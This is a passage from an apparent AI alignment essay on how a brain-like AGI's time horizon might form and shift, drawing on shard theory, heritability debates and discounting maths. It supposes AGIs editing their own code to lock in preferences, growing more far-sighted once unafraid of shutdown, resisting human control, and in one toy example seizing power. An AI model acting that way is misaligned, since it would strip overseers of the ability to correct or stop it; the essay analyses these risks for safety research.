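Quintin Pope and Alex Turner draw a more reassuring lesson from human development. Their "shard theory" holds that a person's values are many influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then influence the person in similar situations.

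When shards favour different actions, the outcome is something like a bargain between them. *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* argues that this outcome should be acceptable even if the relative strengths of the shards change somewhat. Its example is that a person would probably get along with a version of themselves who grew up with the rewards for spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. Turner also points out that human reward systems have produced human values billions of times, in people whose brains all learn slightly differently.

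In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the human one. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the visible image more exactly, but a painted copy may also reproduce things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the paint.

If patience is a bargain between shards, changing one of them should usually have a limited effect. Suppose a person's concern for health counts against eating dessert with a strength of 3, their wish to impress a friend adds 2, and their liking for sweet food counts in favour with a strength of 4. They still refuse dessert if the liking becomes 20% stronger, but give in if it becomes 30% stronger. Because the margin differs from one decision to another, their overall behaviour would change gradually as the liking grew. Shard theory also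 fits the finding that Japanese children wait longer for food and American children for gifts, which a single discount rate can't explain.

But Pope and Turner mainly argue that people reliably come to care about certain kinds of things, such as their friends. How far ahead people care is much less predictable, as the wide spread in discount rates shows. An AGI that learned as people do might care about recognisably human things and still have an unpredictable time horizon. Evolution had also filtered the brains in Turner's billions of cases, so those cases provide little evidence about settings that no human has.

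### The argument from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks shard theory underestimates the influence of genes. Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, assume that most of the brain learns from scratch, and they think fairly simple reward circuits specified by genes guide that learning. Miller considers this close to a blank-slate view of the mind, and cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Even religious and political values are moderately heritable, and growing up in the same family has relatively little effect on many of them. Miller also argues that if genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall with age, but for many traits it rises.

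Shard theorists replied that their theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict low heritability. Genes could affect the reward circuits, which may differ considerably between individuals. Fox domestication suggests that these circuits do differ, because breeders could select for tameness only if it varied genetically.

Byrnes goes further and argues that learning from scratch should make personality heritable. If people are born with different reward functions, each will gradually settle into the ways of thinking and acting they find most rewarding. Parents can do little to prevent this. They might praise a child a few times a day, without knowing what the child is thinking, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might be rewarded by them 3,000 times a day. People also need time to find the ideas, friends and jobs that suit them, which would explain why heritability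 rises with age.

This is a good answer to Miller's objection. It also suggests how patience could be heritable even if no gene affected a discount rate. Someone born with a stronger response to approval might take more pride in saving, and someone who finds boredom especially unpleasant might hate to wait.

If Byrnes is right, though, a brain-like AGI's early training might not have a lasting effect on its patience. As long as the system kept learning, its patience would drift towards whatever its reward function reinforced. The evidence from people loosely fits this, since the effect of the patience lessons in Istanbul seemed to shrink over three years, though it didn't vanish. Byrnes accepts that some early learning lasts, such as childhood phobias and regional accents.

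### Do capable agents become far-sighted?

The tasks an AI is trained on could also shape its time horizon. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that short-term aims are useful for solving short problems and long-term aims for solving long ones. If so, training an AI on projects that last for years could make it far-sighted even if its designers intended otherwise.

Some writers on AI alignment make the stronger claim that most programs able to think about the distant future would also care about it, because nobody knows how to build that ability without that concern. Critics reply that intelligence and goals are independent (the orthogonality thesis), so a brilliant AI could still prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. Defenders accept that such an AI is possible but think it would be very unnatural to build.

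Byrnes's model gives a reason to expect the ability to plan far ahead and concern about the distant future to go together. The brain attaches value to an idea, such as eating a certain cake, and the idea doesn't include a date. An AGI that learned to like something it could get within minutes might therefore, once it could plan that far ahead, be attracted to a plan for getting it next year. But Solway and colleagues found no sign that better planners discount less, so any such link in people isn't strong. Capable agents probably tend to be far-sighted, but not always.

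An AGI with human-like discounting might also make itself more patient. Because a hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse as rewards get closer, it would have a reason to lock in today's preferences if it could edit its own code. Suppose it does so on day 0, so that a reward on day t always counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. After T days have passed, a further delay of D days multiplies a reward's value by

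(1 + kT) / (1 + k(T + D)) = 1 / (1 + k′D), where k′ = k / (1 + kT)

The AGI still discounts hyperbolically, but its discount rate k′ falls as time passes. Its half-value delay is 1/k′ = 1/k + T, which grows by one day every day. If the delay starts at 100 days, it is 465 days after a year and more than ten years after a decade. Consistency alone would therefore lengthen the modest horizon that the programmers chose.

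An exponential discounter would have no reason to restrict its future choices, and neither would the forecaster in Gabaix and Laibson's model. So the shape of an AGI's discounting and the reason for it could matter as much as the initial rate.

### Which human buffers would carry over

No one has built a brain-like AGI, so the table below contains inferences from how the human mechanisms seem to work.

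| What affects human patience | Would a brain-like AGI have it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Almost certainly, and it would probably plan better than people | A longer horizon that is more sensitive to the discount rate |
| Habits | Only if it stores and reuses what worked before | A delay before a new discount rate takes full effect |
| Norms | Only with social drives and a suitable upbringing | Could restrain it or make it more patient, depending on the norms |
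| Trust that rewards will come | Probably, but it would face different risks from people | A longer horizon when it expects to keep running |

Good planning is the trait we can most safely expect in a brain-like AGI, because an AGI that planned badly would be of little use. In people, noisy forecasts limit how much a change in the discount rate alters the time horizon. An AGI's forecasts would probably improve as it learned, which would remove that limit. With perfect forecasts, a tenfold cut in the discount rate would make the half-value delay ten times as long.

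Whether an AGI had habits would depend on its design. A system that worked out the best action from scratch every time would have none. Working everything out is slow, so designers would probably let it reuse some earlier decisions. But an AGI that learned faster than people would also unlearn its habits faster, and might adjust to a new discount rate in days, while a person would take years.

Norms are the least likely to carry over. Even with Approval Reward, an AGI wouldn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people who could correct it. People also follow norms partly because they might get caught breaking them, and an AGI far more capable than its supervisors would have less to fear. Byrnes thinks motives such as pride in one's honesty could survive this imbalance of power, but only in an AGI with the right design.

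An AGI wouldn't urgently need money, but it might have reasons to doubt that a future reward would come. Suppose it values only what happens while it is running, discounts at 0.01% a day and thinks there is a 1% chance each day that someone will shut it down. The two rates add to 1.01% a day, so its horizon is about 99 days. If it became confident that nobody would shut it down, its horizon would grow to 10,000 days, or about 27 years, without any change to its parameters.

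The risk of shutdown could also hide a mistake. If a programmer set the AGI's own discount rate ten times too low, its horizon would be about 100 days instead of 99 as long as it expected the same risk. Few tests would detect the difference. Once the risk was gone, the horizon would be 270 years instead of 27.

### Settings that no human has

Studies of people cover only the range of patience that people have. With a median half-value delay of 190 days and an eightfold spread in k per standard deviation, someone two standard deviations less patient than the median has a half-value delay of about three days. Someone two standard deviations more patient has one of about 33 years, although no questionnaire covers delays that long. A programmer could set a brain-like AGI's discount rate to zero, and studies of people provide no evidence about what would happen then.

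The closest human evidence about extreme settings is discouraging, since some Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists develop impulse control disorders. The buffers that keep healthy people's patience steady may have evolved to handle only ordinary variation, and an engineer's mistake could easily be larger.

Developers can also change a setting in every copy of an AGI at once. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of being far-sighted enough to resist human control. If 10,000 systems varied independently, as people partly do, about 100 would be that far-sighted, and some of the other 9,900 might report them or help to stop them. If the systems were identical copies, there would be a 99% chance that none were that far-sighted and a 1% chance that all 10,000 were. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but identical copies couldn't be used to guard against one another.

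Copying has an advantage too, because researchers could run two copies of an AGI that differed in a single number, which they can't do with people. To detect the problems described so far, they would have to try many values of that number, let each copy keep learning for a long time, and vary how likely it thought shutdown was. Running these tests on a system already capable of causing serious harm would be risky, so developers should start with weaker systems.

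### Lengthening and shortening a horizon

If an AGI's time horizon is fragile, developers could shorten it on purpose by changing one number, but a typo, a thief who had stolen the code or the AGI itself could lengthen it the same way. Developers would be less likely to notice a mistake that lengthened the horizon than one that shortened it. They would probably investigate if an AGI was too short-sighted to do well at long projects, but one that was too far-sighted might do those projects very well and give them no reason to investigate.

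If the horizon is robust, small mistakes matter less, but lowering the discount factor alone won't make the system short-sighted. In Byrnes's account, an AGI with a lower discount factor might still find the thought of a distant goal attractive enough to act on. Developers would also have to change what it had learned to value, how far ahead it planned or what rewards it received. If they lowered only the discount factor, they might wrongly believe they had made the system safe.

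The time horizon of a brain-like AGI could well be easy to lengthen and hard to shorten, which would combine the drawbacks of a fragile horizon with those of a robust one. Better forecasts, a lower discount rate, training on long projects, edits to its own code and less fear of shutdown could each make it more far-sighted, so developers would have to control all of them to keep it short-sighted. The human evidence doesn't establish this asymmetry, but it gives little reason to expect the opposite one, because the mechanisms most likely to carry over from people extend patience.

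Developers might not need a far-sighted AGI. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they don't have to build systems whose long-term goals would stay safe however hard the systems pursued them, and that this is most reassuring at intermediate levels of capability. People could do the long-term planning themselves and give an AI one short task at a time. That would work for a good deal of research and engineering, but it would be harder to maintain if a competitor could earn more by letting an AI run a whole company for years.

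Another approach is to focus less on how far ahead an AGI looks and more on what it wants along the way. In a toy example from Byrnes, an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock that person somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it over later. If the AI wants the person to keep their power continuously, that plan fails from the first day, however patient the AI is.
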